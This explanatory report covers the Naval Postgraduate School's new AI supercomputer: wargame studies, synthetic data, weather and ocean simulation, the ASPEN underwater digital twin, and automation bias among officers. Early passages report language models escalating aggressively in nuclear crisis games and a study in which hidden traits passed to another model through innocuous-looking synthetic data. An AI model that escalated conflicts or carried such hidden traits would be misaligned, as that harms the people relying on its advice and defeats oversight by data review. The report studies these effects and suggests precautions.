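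These results are alarming, but no people played the same game, so the results don't show whether officers would have been more careful. Twenty-one games is also a small sample, and the game was about a nuclear crisis and offered nuclear moves. The setup clearly mattered, because GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with OpenAI models that simulated the same teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The humans and models made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive and differed from the humans on individual actions. When the models acted out the discussion within a team, the simulated players agreed with each other far too readily. Describing the simulated players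 as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

Those models are now old, so the particular gaps may have closed or changed. The finding about personalities is still a reason for caution about using a language model to stand in for a foreign commander, because researchers would have to show that the model responds to the description it is given. NPS is well placed to do this kind of work. It could run one fixed model through the same crisis hundreds of times, changing only the deadline or the wording of the orders, and compare the results with those of its own officer students. The human comparison would be harder to arrange, since each game takes hours of several people's time.

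### When the training data are artificial

The school plans to train models on synthetic data. A simulator could generate correctly labeled sonar echoes from a type of submarine that the Navy has seldom recorded, and a language model could write thousands of realistic but invented intelligence reports. The important test of a model trained on such data is how well it performs on real examples set aside from the start. If those examples are secret, the test has to take place on another network, so a good score on more artificial data in Monterey would be weak evidence that the model works on real data.

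Errors in the source carry over into the new model. If the simulator makes every echo slightly too clean, a network may learn to recognise clean echoes and then fail at sea. Varying the noise, depth and salinity may help, as may adding even a few real recordings, but more simulated data alone won't fix the problem.

Repeated use of synthetic data can also make rare events disappear. Suppose 1% of real reports describe an unusual manoeuvre, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 100 new reports. The chance that none of them describes the manoeuvre is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A second model trained only on those reports would then never learn that the manoeuvre exists, and neither would any model trained only on its output. This is a serious fault for a navy, because unusual cases are often the ones it most needs to prepare for.

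In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a small language model on text from the previous one, and the output eventually became repetitive nonsense. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that models avoided this collapse when researchers kept the original data and added the synthetic data to it. The school can therefore reduce the risk by keeping all its real data, but this helps little on subjects where it has none.

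Synthetic data can also carry traits that no reader would notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers. After they fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the lists, it named owls as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins. If NPS used one model to write training data for another, reading the data would not be enough to catch such traits, but choosing unrelated models would be an easy precaution.

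## Running simulations and building digital twins

Weather and ocean research made up much of the public case for the DGX GB300, and NPS has long experience in it. Some of its researchers work on models that solve the equations of physics, but the machine isn't very well suited to these. It is much better suited to AI models that learn from past weather. The school has also received a ready-made simulator for underwater vehicles, though it is doubtful whether the machine can run all of it.

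### How a physics-based forecast works

A physics-based weather model divides the air into a grid of boxes and gives each box a single temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. The starting values come from satellites, balloons, ships and weather stations. The computer works out how much air, heat and momentum will pass between neighbouring boxes over the next few seconds or minutes, updates every box, and repeats this until it reaches the end of the forecast. Ocean models do the same with temperature, salinity and currents.

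The simplest case is wind carrying cold air along a row of boxes. If u is the wind speed, Δx the width of a box and Δt the length of a time step, then:

new T = T − (u × Δt ÷ Δx) × (T − upwind T)

Suppose the boxes are 1,000 metres wide, the wind blows at 10 metres a second, and a box at 12°C has air at 10°C upwind of it. With a 50-second step, the bracket comes to 0.5 and the box cools to 11°C. With a 200-second step, it comes to 2 and the box cools to 8°C, colder than any of the air around it. Errors like this grow with every step until the forecast is useless. In a simple scheme, the step therefore has to be short enough that nothing crosses more than about one box in one step.

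This is why fine grids are so expensive. Halving the horizontal spacing puts four boxes where there was one. It also halves the longest safe time step, so the computer has to take twice as many steps, and the total cost rises about eightfold (4 × 2). Making the layers thinner as well would cost more still. The table applies the rule to a model of the whole globe with a fixed number of layers:

| Grid spacing | Columns of boxes | Cost compared with 50 km |
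|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 204,000 | 1 |
| 10 km | 5.1 million | 125 |
| 3 km | 57 million | 4,600 |
| 1 km | 510 million | 125,000 |
| 220 m | 10.5 billion | 12 million |

The model has to estimate anything smaller than a box. A thunderstorm fits inside a 10-kilometre box, so the program uses a formula for the average effect of such storms. At a spacing of a few kilometres, it can begin to simulate the storms themselves, though still not very well. *How Fine Can Global Storm Models Get?* (Owen, 2026) describes "popcorn-like" patterns of simulated rain that is too intense and too localised. Earlier research suggested that a spacing of about 200 metres is fine enough to capture the inside of a storm. A team has now used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to run the first global simulation of this type at 220 metres, and studied an eight-hour period.

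### Do most models use a 50-kilometre grid?

The Next Web reported that most weather models use grid cells roughly 50 kilometres across, and attributed the comparison to Captain Owen. This is wrong about current weather forecasting. The US Air Force's global simulations already had a grid spacing of 17 kilometres in 2021, when a new computer let researchers reduce it to 10, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *US Air Force, ORNL launch next generation global weather forecasting system* (2021). The main American civilian model uses a spacing of about 13 kilometres and the leading European one about 9.

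Ocean models are similar. HYCOM, a global ocean forecast system, has a resolution of about 0.08 degrees, or 9 kilometres from north to south. Defense Department researchers already wanted to reduce the spacing of their ocean grids from tens of kilometres to a few in 2000, according to Route Fifty's *Defense supercomputer models all oceans at once* (2000).

The figure may have come from climate models, many of which use boxes of 50 kilometres or more because they simulate decades. Or Owen may have been thinking of the smallest weather features that a model can represent properly. A model needs several boxes across a feature to get its shape and movement right, so a 9-kilometre grid blurs most features much smaller than about 50 kilometres.

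A local forecast needs a fine grid only over its own area. A square of sea 200 kilometres on a side has only 40,000 grid columns at a spacing of 1 kilometre. Forecasting it takes 50 times as many time steps as the coarse global model in the table, and about ten times as much computation. A global forecast can supply the conditions at the edges of the square. The Naval Research Laboratory developed a regional model of this type, COAMPS, in Monterey. Monterey County Now reported that the Fleet Numerical centre has its own HPE Cray supercomputer for weather and ocean prediction.

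The Navy therefore does not need the DGX GB300 to run forecasts on a grid finer than 50 kilometres. The machine could still help researchers improve local forecasts, but a finer grid alone won't make up for missing observations. If no buoy or ship has measured the wind off a beach, the model starts from a guess there, whatever its resolution.

### The tropical cyclone study

The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) illustrates its page on the DGX GB300 with an image from research on tropical cyclones. In the published study behind this research, *A GPU-accelerated simulation of rapid intensification of a tropical cyclone*, Kang, Giraldo and Camp (2025) used a different computer. They ran their performance tests on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with Nvidia A100 GPUs, more than a year before the launch in Monterey. Frank Giraldo is an applied mathematician at NPS, where Soonpil Kang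 was a research fellow, and Seth Camp works for Nvidia.

The researchers studied rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds strengthen by around 30 knots within a day. It is hard to predict because it depends on both small-scale air movements inside the storm and the weather around it. Their model, xNUMA, divides the air into blocks and describes each quantity within a block by a smooth curve through several points. Simpler methods cause more artificial smoothing, which can damp the storm's response to heating.

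The simulated region was 800 kilometres square and 20 kilometres high. The storm began as an idealised vortex whose winds peaked at 21.5 metres a second, 50 kilometres from the centre. The researchers then added heat in the pattern that aircraft radar had observed in Hurricane Guillermo in 1997. They simulated six hours in half-second steps, with horizontal spacings of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 kilometres.

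At every grid spacing, the average wind circling the storm rose by more than 20 metres a second, above the researchers' threshold of 13 for rapid intensification. This average changed little once the grid was finer than 2 kilometres, but the strongest wind varied more. A 2-kilometre grid may therefore be enough to study the storm's overall strength but not its worst gusts.

The study did not show that the model could have forecast the intensification. The model's heating came from measurements of a real storm that was already intensifying. In a forecast, the model would have to calculate that heating from moisture and clouds. The simulated storm also had no background wind. The researchers plan to add rain processes and start simulations from observed conditions.

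Most of the paper is about speed. On the 2-kilometre grid, each step took 0.536 seconds on four A100 GPUs and 5.563 seconds on the CPUs, so the GPUs were about 10.4 times as fast. At these speeds, the 43,200 steps needed to simulate six hours of weather would take about 6.4 hours on the GPUs and 2.8 days on the CPUs. Even the GPU version would run slightly slower than real time, so a forecaster would need more GPUs.

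The paper describes a comparison of four GPUs with 128 CPUs, but the 128 must be processor cores, because that AMD chip has 64 cores and the paper's energy figures fit two chips at 280 watts each. One A100 was therefore about as fast as five CPU chips, which is still a good result. The GPUs also used about a fifth of the energy per step, although the researchers calculated this from maximum power ratings rather than measuring it.

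Halving the grid spacing in this study took only about four times as much computation, because the researchers used the same half-second time step on every grid. They could do so partly because xNUMA handles fast waves, such as sound, with a method that stays stable over longer steps. Researchers can also reduce computation by using small grid boxes only where the storm has to be simulated in fine detail, as Tissaoui, Guimond, Giraldo and colleagues (2024) did in *Accelerating Simulations of Tropical Cyclones using Adaptive Mesh Refinement*.

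The DGX GB300 may not run xNUMA much faster than Delta does. All the performance tests used FP64. On Delta, the most demanding part of the code reached about 12% of the A100's top FP64 speed, or 0.9 teraflops per GPU. The GPUs in Monterey can do at most about 1.4 teraflops each at FP64. They read memory around five times as fast as an A100, but their FP64 speed would limit this part of the code to at most about 1.5 times its speed on an A100. Delta also has 400 A100s, compared with 72 GPUs in Monterey, so the older computer in Illinois is probably better for running the program as published.

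### Forecasts learned from past weather

An AI weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather, and it forecasts without solving these equations. In training, developers typically give it the state of the atmosphere at one moment and correct its prediction for six hours later. To forecast ten days ahead, the computer feeds each prediction back in as the next starting point, which takes 40 steps, compared with 2,880 for a physics model with five-minute steps.

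The data on past weather usually comes from a reanalysis, a reconstruction that scientists make by fitting a physics-based model to old observations. AI forecasts therefore still depend on physics-based models for their training data, and usually for their starting conditions too.

The DGX GB300 can do this job at full scale. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, its influential 2023 weather model, in about four weeks on 32 of Google's own AI chips. The school's machine has about twenty times the combined 16-bit speed of those chips, so repeating the training might take a day and a half in theory, or perhaps a week in practice. Researchers would then have time to train several versions and compare them, which would be impossible at NPS with a large language model.

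In 2025, some of these models were already more accurate than physics-based ones. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its AI model into regular service that February and reported gains of up to 20% over its physics-based model on some measures. In a preliminary analysis of that year's Atlantic hurricane season by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that hurricane forecasters were increasingly using AI by October 2026.

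Some newer models aim at longer forecasts or finer detail. Paul (2026), in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, notes that the most trusted models are rarely accurate beyond two weeks. If the six-week model works, it would be valuable for planning a deployment, though forecasts at that range are generally more useful for a region's average conditions than for the weather on a given day. *Introducing Vernier*, from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, describes a model that sharpens American government forecasts 30-fold by learning how the land affects surface weather. Vernier comes closer to the local forecasts that Captain Owen wants, but Ai2 trained it only on data from weather stations, and there are few of those at sea.

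Blurring is a known weakness of AI forecasts and comes from how developers score them in training. Suppose a squall with winds of 40 knots is equally likely to hit either of two harbours. A forecast of 40 knots at one and calm at the other will be perfect half the time. The other half, it will be wrong by 40 knots at both, for a squared error of 40² + 40² = 3,200. Its average squared error is therefore 1,600. A forecast of 20 knots at both harbours always has a squared error of 20² + 20² = 800. Training that minimises squared error therefore favours the second forecast, although neither harbour will have winds of 20 knots. Newer models reduce the problem by producing many separate forecasts, each putting the squall in one place.

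Errors in predicting rare events are harder to fix. In 2025, Qiang Sun and colleagues at the University of Chicago removed all the stronger hurricanes from a model's training data, then tested it on the strongest ones, which it consistently underestimated. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still predict them there to some extent because it had learned from storms elsewhere. These results suggest that a model may be able to predict a storm that is unusual for its region if similar storms have occurred elsewhere, but may underestimate one stronger than any on record.

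A navy also needs forecasts of things that few instruments have measured, such as temperatures deep in the ocean. An AI model trained on a reconstruction of the ocean will learn any errors in it, and there may be too few real measurements to reveal them.

### Which simulations need FP64

Whether a simulation needs FP64 depends mostly on whether it has to add many small changes to large numbers. Air pressure at sea level is about 100,000 pascals. FP32 keeps about seven digits, so near that value the gap between the numbers it can store is 0.0078 pascals. Suppose the pressure should fall by 24 pascals an hour and the model takes half-second steps. Each step should lower the pressure by 0.0033 pascals. That is less than half the gap, so the computer rounds the result back to the previous pressure, and the pressure never falls. Over six hours, the model would miss a drop of 144 pascals.

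Using FP64 avoids this, and so does storing only the difference from a fixed reference pressure. For a difference of around 500 pascals, FP32 works in steps of about 0.00003 pascals, which is precise enough. xNUMA already stores density and temperature this way, so it might adapt to FP32 fairly well, though the researchers would have to test that.

Weather services have shown that such changes can work. The European Centre switched most of its atmospheric model to FP32 in 2021 and used the time saved to add vertical layers to some of its forecasts. This approach, called mixed precision, keeps FP64 for sensitive calculations, such as long sums and very slow changes, and uses shorter numbers for the rest.

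Mixed precision could recover a lot of speed on the DGX GB300, which is 60 times as fast at FP32 as at FP64. If a program spends all its time on arithmetic and 90% of that work can move to FP32, the program would run in 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 60 = 0.115 of its original time, or nearly nine times as fast. The 10% left in FP64 would then take up most of the running time, and limits on memory speed would reduce the gain further.

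FP64 emulation would probably recover much less, because a weather model mostly combines values at each point with those at a few neighbouring points and seldom multiplies large matrices (grids of numbers). xNUMA does multiply matrices, but in these tests they were only six numbers wide. If a program spent a fifth of its time on suitable multiplications, even making them instantaneous would speed it up by only 25%.

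| Job | Precision it usually needs | Fit with the DGX GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Training an AI weather model | Mostly 16 bits or fewer | Good |
| Short regional forecast | Mostly FP32, if someone adapts the code | Reasonable |
| xNUMA as published | FP64 | Poor |
| Ocean simulation over many years | FP32, with FP64 for slow changes and totals | Mixed |
| Tracking orbital debris | FP64 | Poor |
| Physics of an underwater vehicle | FP32 | Good, if the software runs |

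The table includes orbital debris because Randolph Pugh mentioned it to NVIDIA as an example of what the school would like to predict. An object in low orbit is about 7 million metres from the Earth's centre, and at that distance FP32 can store positions only to the nearest half metre. Rounding could shift the object by up to 25 centimetres at every step of a simulation, which may have millions of steps.

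### ASPEN and the software under it

The most developed digital twin project linked to the machine is ASPEN (Advanced Simulation for Planning and Enhanced Navigation), a simulator for uncrewed underwater vehicles. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, developed ASPEN and transferred it to NPS. Nvidia wrote at the launch that the school had developed ASPEN through its partnership with MITRE, but Nvidia's October 2025 account credits MITRE.

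The *Technology Transfer Package*, a set of undated guides for NPS, gives the most detailed descriptions. The guides warrant some caution because they are on a general web host rather than an official MITRE or Navy site. According to the package's *Executive Overview*, MITRE delivered five collections of code and data, including 9.5 gigabytes of vehicle models and ocean environments.

ASPEN runs on three pieces of Nvidia software:

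- **Omniverse** stores and displays the three-dimensional scene. It uses a file format, originally from the film studio Pixar, that records which objects exist, where they are and what they look like.
- **Isaac Sim** is a robotics simulator that runs inside Omniverse. It calculates movements and collisions, and produces the readings that a vehicle's cameras and other sensors would give.
- **fVDB** handles large three-dimensional datasets on a GPU. ASPEN uses it to look up the temperature, salinity and current at any point in the water.

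fVDB saves memory by storing data only where there is something to store. Suppose researchers want to cover a bay 10 kilometres square and 200 metres deep with one-metre boxes. That is 20 billion boxes. With a temperature, a salinity and three numbers for the current in each, at four bytes per number, the full grid would take up 400 gigabytes, more than one of the school's GPUs can hold. If only 1% of the water needs such fine detail, that part takes up 4 gigabytes.

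### One vehicle in ASPEN

The package's first example involves a REMUS 100 in Dabob Bay, a steep-sided inlet in Washington State. The REMUS 100 is a torpedo-shaped survey vehicle that weighs about 30 kilograms, and the Navy uses it to look for mines. The *Technical Architecture Guide* describes most of what follows.

Researchers begin with the environment, taking the shape of the seabed from surveys and the temperature, salinity and currents from ocean models such as HYCOM. ASPEN converts latitude, longitude and depth into metres from a local starting point, puts the water data into fVDB and builds a solid seabed that the vehicle can collide with. A new location takes one or two days of data processing.

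They then add the vehicle. Its physics model covers movement along three axes and rotation around them, with forces from the propeller, drag, buoyancy and the water that the hull has to push along as it speeds up. A settings file gives its sensors and guidance system, and the researchers set a series of waypoints. From then on, ASPEN repeats the same cycle, typically 60 times per simulated second:

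1. It looks up the water conditions at the vehicle's position.
2. The guidance program compares the estimated position with the next waypoint and sets the steering.
3. The physics model adds up the forces and moves the vehicle.
4. The sensor models produce new readings, with errors added on purpose.
5. ASPEN updates the scene and records the result.

Suppose the vehicle moves through the water at 1.5 metres a second, the waypoint is due north, and a current pushes east at 0.5 metres a second. If the vehicle pointed north, it would be 300 metres too far east after ten minutes. The guidance program should aim about 19 degrees west of north, which cancels the drift and leaves a northward speed of 1.4 metres a second.

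To do this, it needs the vehicle's position, and GPS signals don't reach far underwater. The main substitute is inertial navigation, which measures acceleration and adds it up to get speed and then position. Small errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.001 metres per second squared puts the position off by ½ × 0.001 × 600² = 180 metres after ten minutes. ASPEN includes this drift, so researchers can test whether a vehicle can still navigate.

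Simulating sonar requires a model of how sound travels, because differences in temperature and salinity bend its path. A vehicle may fail to detect an object well within range because the sound curves away from the object. ASPEN can use Bellhop, a program that traces many possible paths through the water and calculates how much the sound weakens along each. Bellhop is optional, so a simulated mission run without it could leave out the bending and still look normal.

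### From the pool back to the model

MITRE also tests real vehicles in an indoor pool at its BlueTech Lab in Bedford, Massachusetts. The vehicles are tethered to communication lines and send their readings to computers in Virginia, according to NVIDIA's *Using AI to Better Understand the Ocean*. Those computers use Omniverse to build a twin of what each vehicle observes as it moves, and the team uses the twin to improve the vehicle's steering before releasing it at sea. Nvidia says ASPEN takes in data from this lab, but neither organisation has published the size of the errors found or the corrections made.

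Researchers might correct a model's drag coefficient by comparing predicted and measured speeds. At a steady speed, the propeller's thrust equals the drag, which grows roughly with the square of the speed. If the model predicts 1.8 metres a second at a certain thrust but the real vehicle reaches only 1.6, the model's drag coefficient is too low, and researchers should multiply it by (1.8 ÷ 1.6)², or about 1.27. They should then check the new value on different runs, such as turns at other speeds, because the added drag may be compensating for another error, such as an overestimate of the propeller's thrust.

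Researchers need sea trials to test the parts of the model that depend on ocean conditions. If the pool holds fresh water, a 30-kilogram vehicle that neither sinks nor rises in it would have about 0.75 kilograms of extra lift in seawater, which is about 2.5% denser. The pool also lacks tides, layers of different temperature and the long distances over which navigation errors build up.

### Can the DGX GB300 run Isaac Sim?

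Nvidia does not officially support Isaac Sim on the DGX GB300. The clearest obstacle is that the school's 36 Grace CPUs use the Arm design, while most desktop and server computers use x86. NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Requirements* limits Arm support to the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer.

Isaac Sim may also not support the DGX GB300's Blackwell Ultra GPUs. It produces realistic camera images by ray tracing, which follows paths of light through the scene. It requires GPUs with RT cores, the circuits in Nvidia's graphics chips that handle ray tracing, so it does not support the A100 or H100. Nvidia states the same rule for version 5.1, which ASPEN uses. Neither list of requirements mentions the Blackwell Ultra, but it belongs to the same line of AI chips as the A100 and H100.

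Nvidia's *Technical Requirements* for Omniverse suggests that some rendering may work anyway. Its table for the B200 and B300 lists support for two features that clean up ray-traced images, but not for several that speed up rendering. Nvidia recommends the RTX PRO 6000, a graphics card, and does not guarantee support for GPUs outside its RTX graphics range.

Users who have tried Isaac Sim on B200 servers have had mixed results. According to the forum thread *PhysX GPU Not Working on DGX Spark (GB10 Blackwell, ARM64)*, one user's B200 rendered scenes quickly, but the physics ran on the CPU and the GPU was almost idle. In 2026 another user, isouvickc, reported in *Isaacsim/IsaacLab is getting stuck in DGX server in headless mode with --enable_cameras* that the program froze whenever it used cameras, though other sensors worked. The GPU physics had failed to start, and the camera software was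 apparently waiting for data from it. This user's driver was apparently newer than the one Nvidia recommends, which may have contributed to the problem. These two reports are weak evidence of how Isaac Sim would run on the machine in Monterey.

ASPEN's guides do not mention any of this for the school's machine. The *Hardware Guide* warns of "compatibility unknowns" on the DGX Spark because of its Arm processor, yet it recommends the DGX GB300, which also has Arm processors, for fleets of more than 100 vehicles. It cites more than an exaflops of computing power, but that figure is for FP4 precision, and vehicle physics needs at least FP32. According to the guides, one RTX GPU can simulate 10 to 20 vehicles in real time. Seventy-two GPUs could plausibly simulate hundreds if the software ran properly on them, but there is no published test.

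It would probably make sense for NPS to train steering programs and ocean models on the DGX GB300 and produce the camera images on machines with RTX graphics cards. This fits Nvidia's October 2025 description, in which NPS would train models on the DGX GB300 and then run simulations in Isaac Sim, on a computer Nvidia did not specify. The school already uses laptops and Dell GPU clusters for its digital twin projects, according to MeriTalk's *Model, Simulate, Decide*, but it is unclear whether those clusters have RTX cards.

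Newer software may make the separation less strict. NVIDIA has developed a physics engine, Newton, whose simplified camera is meant to run on DGX systems. Its images are less realistic, but they include colour and distance, which may be enough to train a vehicle to avoid obstacles. Newton works with a later version of Isaac Sim than the one ASPEN uses, so someone would have to adapt ASPEN first.

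### How to validate a twin

Validation means checking a twin against the real thing for a particular purpose. A twin that predicts battery use well may still be too inaccurate to steer a vehicle between rocks. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand how large an error they can accept, perhaps 20 metres after an hour, and compare the twin's predictions with results from missions they did not use to build or correct it.

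They should also compare the twin with a much simpler method, such as calculating a vehicle's position from its speed, heading and the average current. An ASPEN prediction accurate to within 50 metres would be impressive if the simpler method missed by 300 metres, but not if it missed by 55.

A twin should also accurately estimate the uncertainty in its predictions. Researchers can simulate a mission 1,000 times with slightly different currents and sensor errors, then draw the area that contains 90% of the end points. The real vehicle should finish inside this area on about 18 of 20 missions. If it does so on only 14, the predicted areas are almost certainly too small, because a correct method would give a result that low only about 1% of the time.

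A bigger computer can run more simulations, but more runs do not fix a wrong assumption. Suppose the model has an eastward current of 0.5 metres a second, give or take 0.05, when the real current is 0.8. Over ten minutes, the simulated vehicles would drift between 270 and 330 metres, whether there were a hundred of them or a million. The real vehicle would drift 480 metres. The close agreement among the runs would make the forecast look reliable.

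Varying the conditions widely in training, known as domain randomisation, can make a steering program more robust. A researcher might vary drag by 30% in either direction and currents from zero to one metre a second. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a paper on Nvidia's framework for training robots, describes tools for doing this. The method works only if the real values fall within the chosen ranges and the simulation includes the effects that matter. In *Learning to Dock*, Chang (2025) studied which real-world factors contribute most to the gap between simulated and real docking of underwater vehicles. The results would help researchers decide what to vary.

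In 2023 Integer Technologies, a defence contractor, announced that it had finished testing a similar digital twin system at sea on a REMUS 100. The system used sensor readings and fast simulations to inform decisions during a mission (Wylie, 2023, *UUV Digital Twin Architecture At-Sea Testing Concluded*). This shows that the idea is practical on a vehicle that ASPEN also models, but completing a test doesn't establish accuracy, and Integer tested a different system.

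### When a realistic twin misleads

Good graphics can make weak data look precise. ASPEN has a 10-metre map of the seabed in Dabob Bay, but the bay is only a few kilometres wide, and HYCOM's grid boxes are about 9 kilometres from north to south. If researchers relied on HYCOM alone, they might get only one or two values for the current at each depth across the whole bay. The simulated vehicle would then pass over a detailed slope in water that moves almost uniformly, while real currents would bend around the slope. A local ocean model would help, but a viewer couldn't tell from the picture which model the currents came from. The package also includes a glider with a three-dimensional model but no physics model, so it can appear in a scene but won't move as a real one would.

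The package's control screen is a clearer case, because its demonstration uses invented data. According to the *ASPEN Demo Playbook*, the screen shows vehicles on missions in places like the Strait of Hormuz, with battery levels, alerts, military symbols and an estimated probability of success. These come from a stand-in program that the guide calls "indistinguishable from a live connection". According to the *Setup Guide*, the link to the real simulation is still under development. The demonstration separately includes a real run in Isaac Sim. Testing a screen on invented data is reasonable, but an admiral who watched the first part without an explanation might well believe that ASPEN had calculated the odds.

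The playbook also includes an answer for presenters to give if asked how accurate the physics is. They are to say that each vehicle has more than 37 parameters and that the physics engine is the one used in Nvidia's self-driving car programme. Neither fact measures accuracy. The parameters could be wrong, and an engine's success with cars on roads doesn't show that it can accurately simulate a hull in a tidal current. A useful answer would give the average difference between simulated and real tracks, with the number of missions and the conditions.

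The package's *Thesis Topics* proposes research that could provide such an answer. One student would train a steering program in ASPEN, install it on a BlueROV2, a small commercial underwater robot, and measure how much worse it performed in real water than in ASPEN. Another would build a digital twin of Monterey Bay and check it against observations. Both are still proposals, but a student could start the first with a supported laptop and one robot, without waiting for time on the DGX GB300.

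## Teaching officers to use and question AI

Most AI teaching at NPS could go ahead without the DGX GB300, since courses, hackathons and student research on AI all came before it. The machine lets students attempt bigger projects, but using it doesn't by itself teach them when to distrust a result. Experiments suggest this is surprisingly hard to teach.

### What existed before the machine

NPS teaches AI across its degrees rather than in one department. NVIDIA wrote in October 2025 that students in every curriculum were already doing applied research with AI. That December the school was building a hands-on AI curriculum, according to the NPS Foundation's *December 2025 News Roundup* (2025), with short, intensive projects and experiments that keep a human operator involved. (The Navy has since ordered a change of terms from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", as Simkins reported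 in *A ‘super’ rebrand* (2026), so some courses may get new names.)

The Deep Learning Institute, Nvidia's training arm, gives the faculty teaching toolkits, which typically contain lecture slides and exercises. The school had these by October 2025, and by July 2026 Nvidia described them as part of teaching across departments. They presumably save lecturers a lot of preparation, but they also increase students' exposure to one supplier's products.

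The school also holds regular hackathons, events at which small teams build something in a few days. NVIDIA credits the hackathons with advances in autonomy, ocean research and operations planning, but it doesn't identify the projects. The school and Marine Corps University planned another for September 2026, on using AI in education and training (Vance, *Marine Corps to Hold Joint MCU-NPS AI Learning Initiatives Hackathon*, 2026).

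The leaders of the AI Task Force, first Pugh and then Owen, have been the school's main spokesmen on AI. Owen, then Pugh's deputy, told NVIDIA in October 2025 that the school can connect a project from a hackathon or an independent study with a fleet that will fund or use it.

With the machine, the school can now train large models on campus and run larger simulations. This matters for some theses and much less for ordinary classes. Suppose each of 30 students trains a small language model, with 100 million parameters, on 2 billion tokens. Each run takes 6 × 10⁸ × (2 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or ten minutes on one of the machine's GPUs at 40% of its FP8 peak. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would take under two hours. The school's earlier Nvidia systems could probably handle such a class. When the school and Nvidia launched the machine, neither named a degree or certificate that requires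 it.

Many students would also have to use the supercomputer remotely. Of the 181 people who graduated in March 2026, 59 were distance learners (Naval Postgraduate School, 2026).

### Deciding faster and checking more

The speakers at the launch wanted officers to use AI quickly and to question it. These aims conflict whenever checking the AI's output takes longer than the situation allows.

Admiral Paparo emphasized speed most. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, he wanted forces to "observe, orient, decide, act, assess, learn and adjust faster than any adversary". He also told the students that they would have to supply the judgement and experience that machines lack, but he did not explain whether a commander should sacrifice speed or judgement when the two conflict.

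Owen put more weight on checking AI, and wanted officers to be able to judge a system's limits before using it in military decisions. Rondeau, the school's president, said lasting advantage depends on leaders with the judgement to deter conflict first and fight decisively if they must. Rondeau hardly mentioned speed.

The best way to reconcile these aims is probably to do much of the checking in advance. Suppose an officer has tested a ship-detection model on hundreds of images and found that it works well in clear weather but often fails in fog. The officer can then act quickly on its output in clear weather and ask for a second source in fog. Officers have time for this kind of testing at a graduate school, but not in combat. Still, advance testing covers only the conditions someone thought to test, and an enemy will look for others.

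### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. It can lead a person to act on bad advice, for example by firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer has labelled hostile. It can also lead a person to fail to act on evidence of a problem on another screen because no alarm has sounded.

People can fall into this habit without being lazy or foolish. If a system is right 98% of the time, an officer who checks 50 recommendations will find one error on average. At 20 minutes a check, that takes nearly 17 hours. After a few weeks, most people would check less, and their results would usually be fine.

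The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A course that only warns students about AI could replace over-reliance with aversion.

Officers who rely on AI while still learning face a further risk. *AI in Military Education*, a November 2026 article by Augier and Porchia, borrows three terms from medicine. "Deskilling" is the loss of a skill, "never-skilling" is the failure to develop it, and "mis-skilling" is the learning of bad habits from AI. Augier and Porchia worry that officers who leave analysis and planning to AI will get too little practice with ambiguous problems. An officer who has never planned a supply route by hand may not notice that the computer's route is impossible. The article relies on research in other professions rather than tests of officers, but its warning seems especially relevant to a school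 that wants its own language model to be a general tool.

### Does knowing more about AI help?

The obvious remedy is to teach people more about AI, but the evidence for it is mixed.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice, and could then change their answer. The study varied whether the advice came from a human or an AI system and how competent the adviser was made to sound. It also measured each participant's knowledge of AI and experience with it.

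People with the least AI experience were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The researchers compared this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their competence.

The participants were members of the public, not officers. The experiment also did not assign knowledge of AI at random, so people who knew a lot about it may have differed in other ways, such as being more used to technical work. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a course would move someone along the curve.

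A medical trial comes closer to testing people after a course. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed at least 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor worked through six cases with optional advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. All the doctors had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it clearly didn't fully protect them from bad advice.

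People who know more about AI may be worse at judging their own work with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems with a chatbot's help. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those with more AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately.

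In these studies, knowing more about AI did not reliably reduce over-reliance on it. Only Horowitz and Kahn found a sign of improvement, and only at the highest levels of knowledge. This suggests that a short general course at NPS could do harm if officers leave it feeling like experts. A two-year degree with a lot of practical testing might do better, but none of these studies examined one.

Having officers make their own decision before they see the AI's answer may help more than giving them more information. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways to make people think before accepting AI advice. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did, but participants liked them less, which is a problem for a tool that people can choose not to use.

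### The strike on a school in Minab

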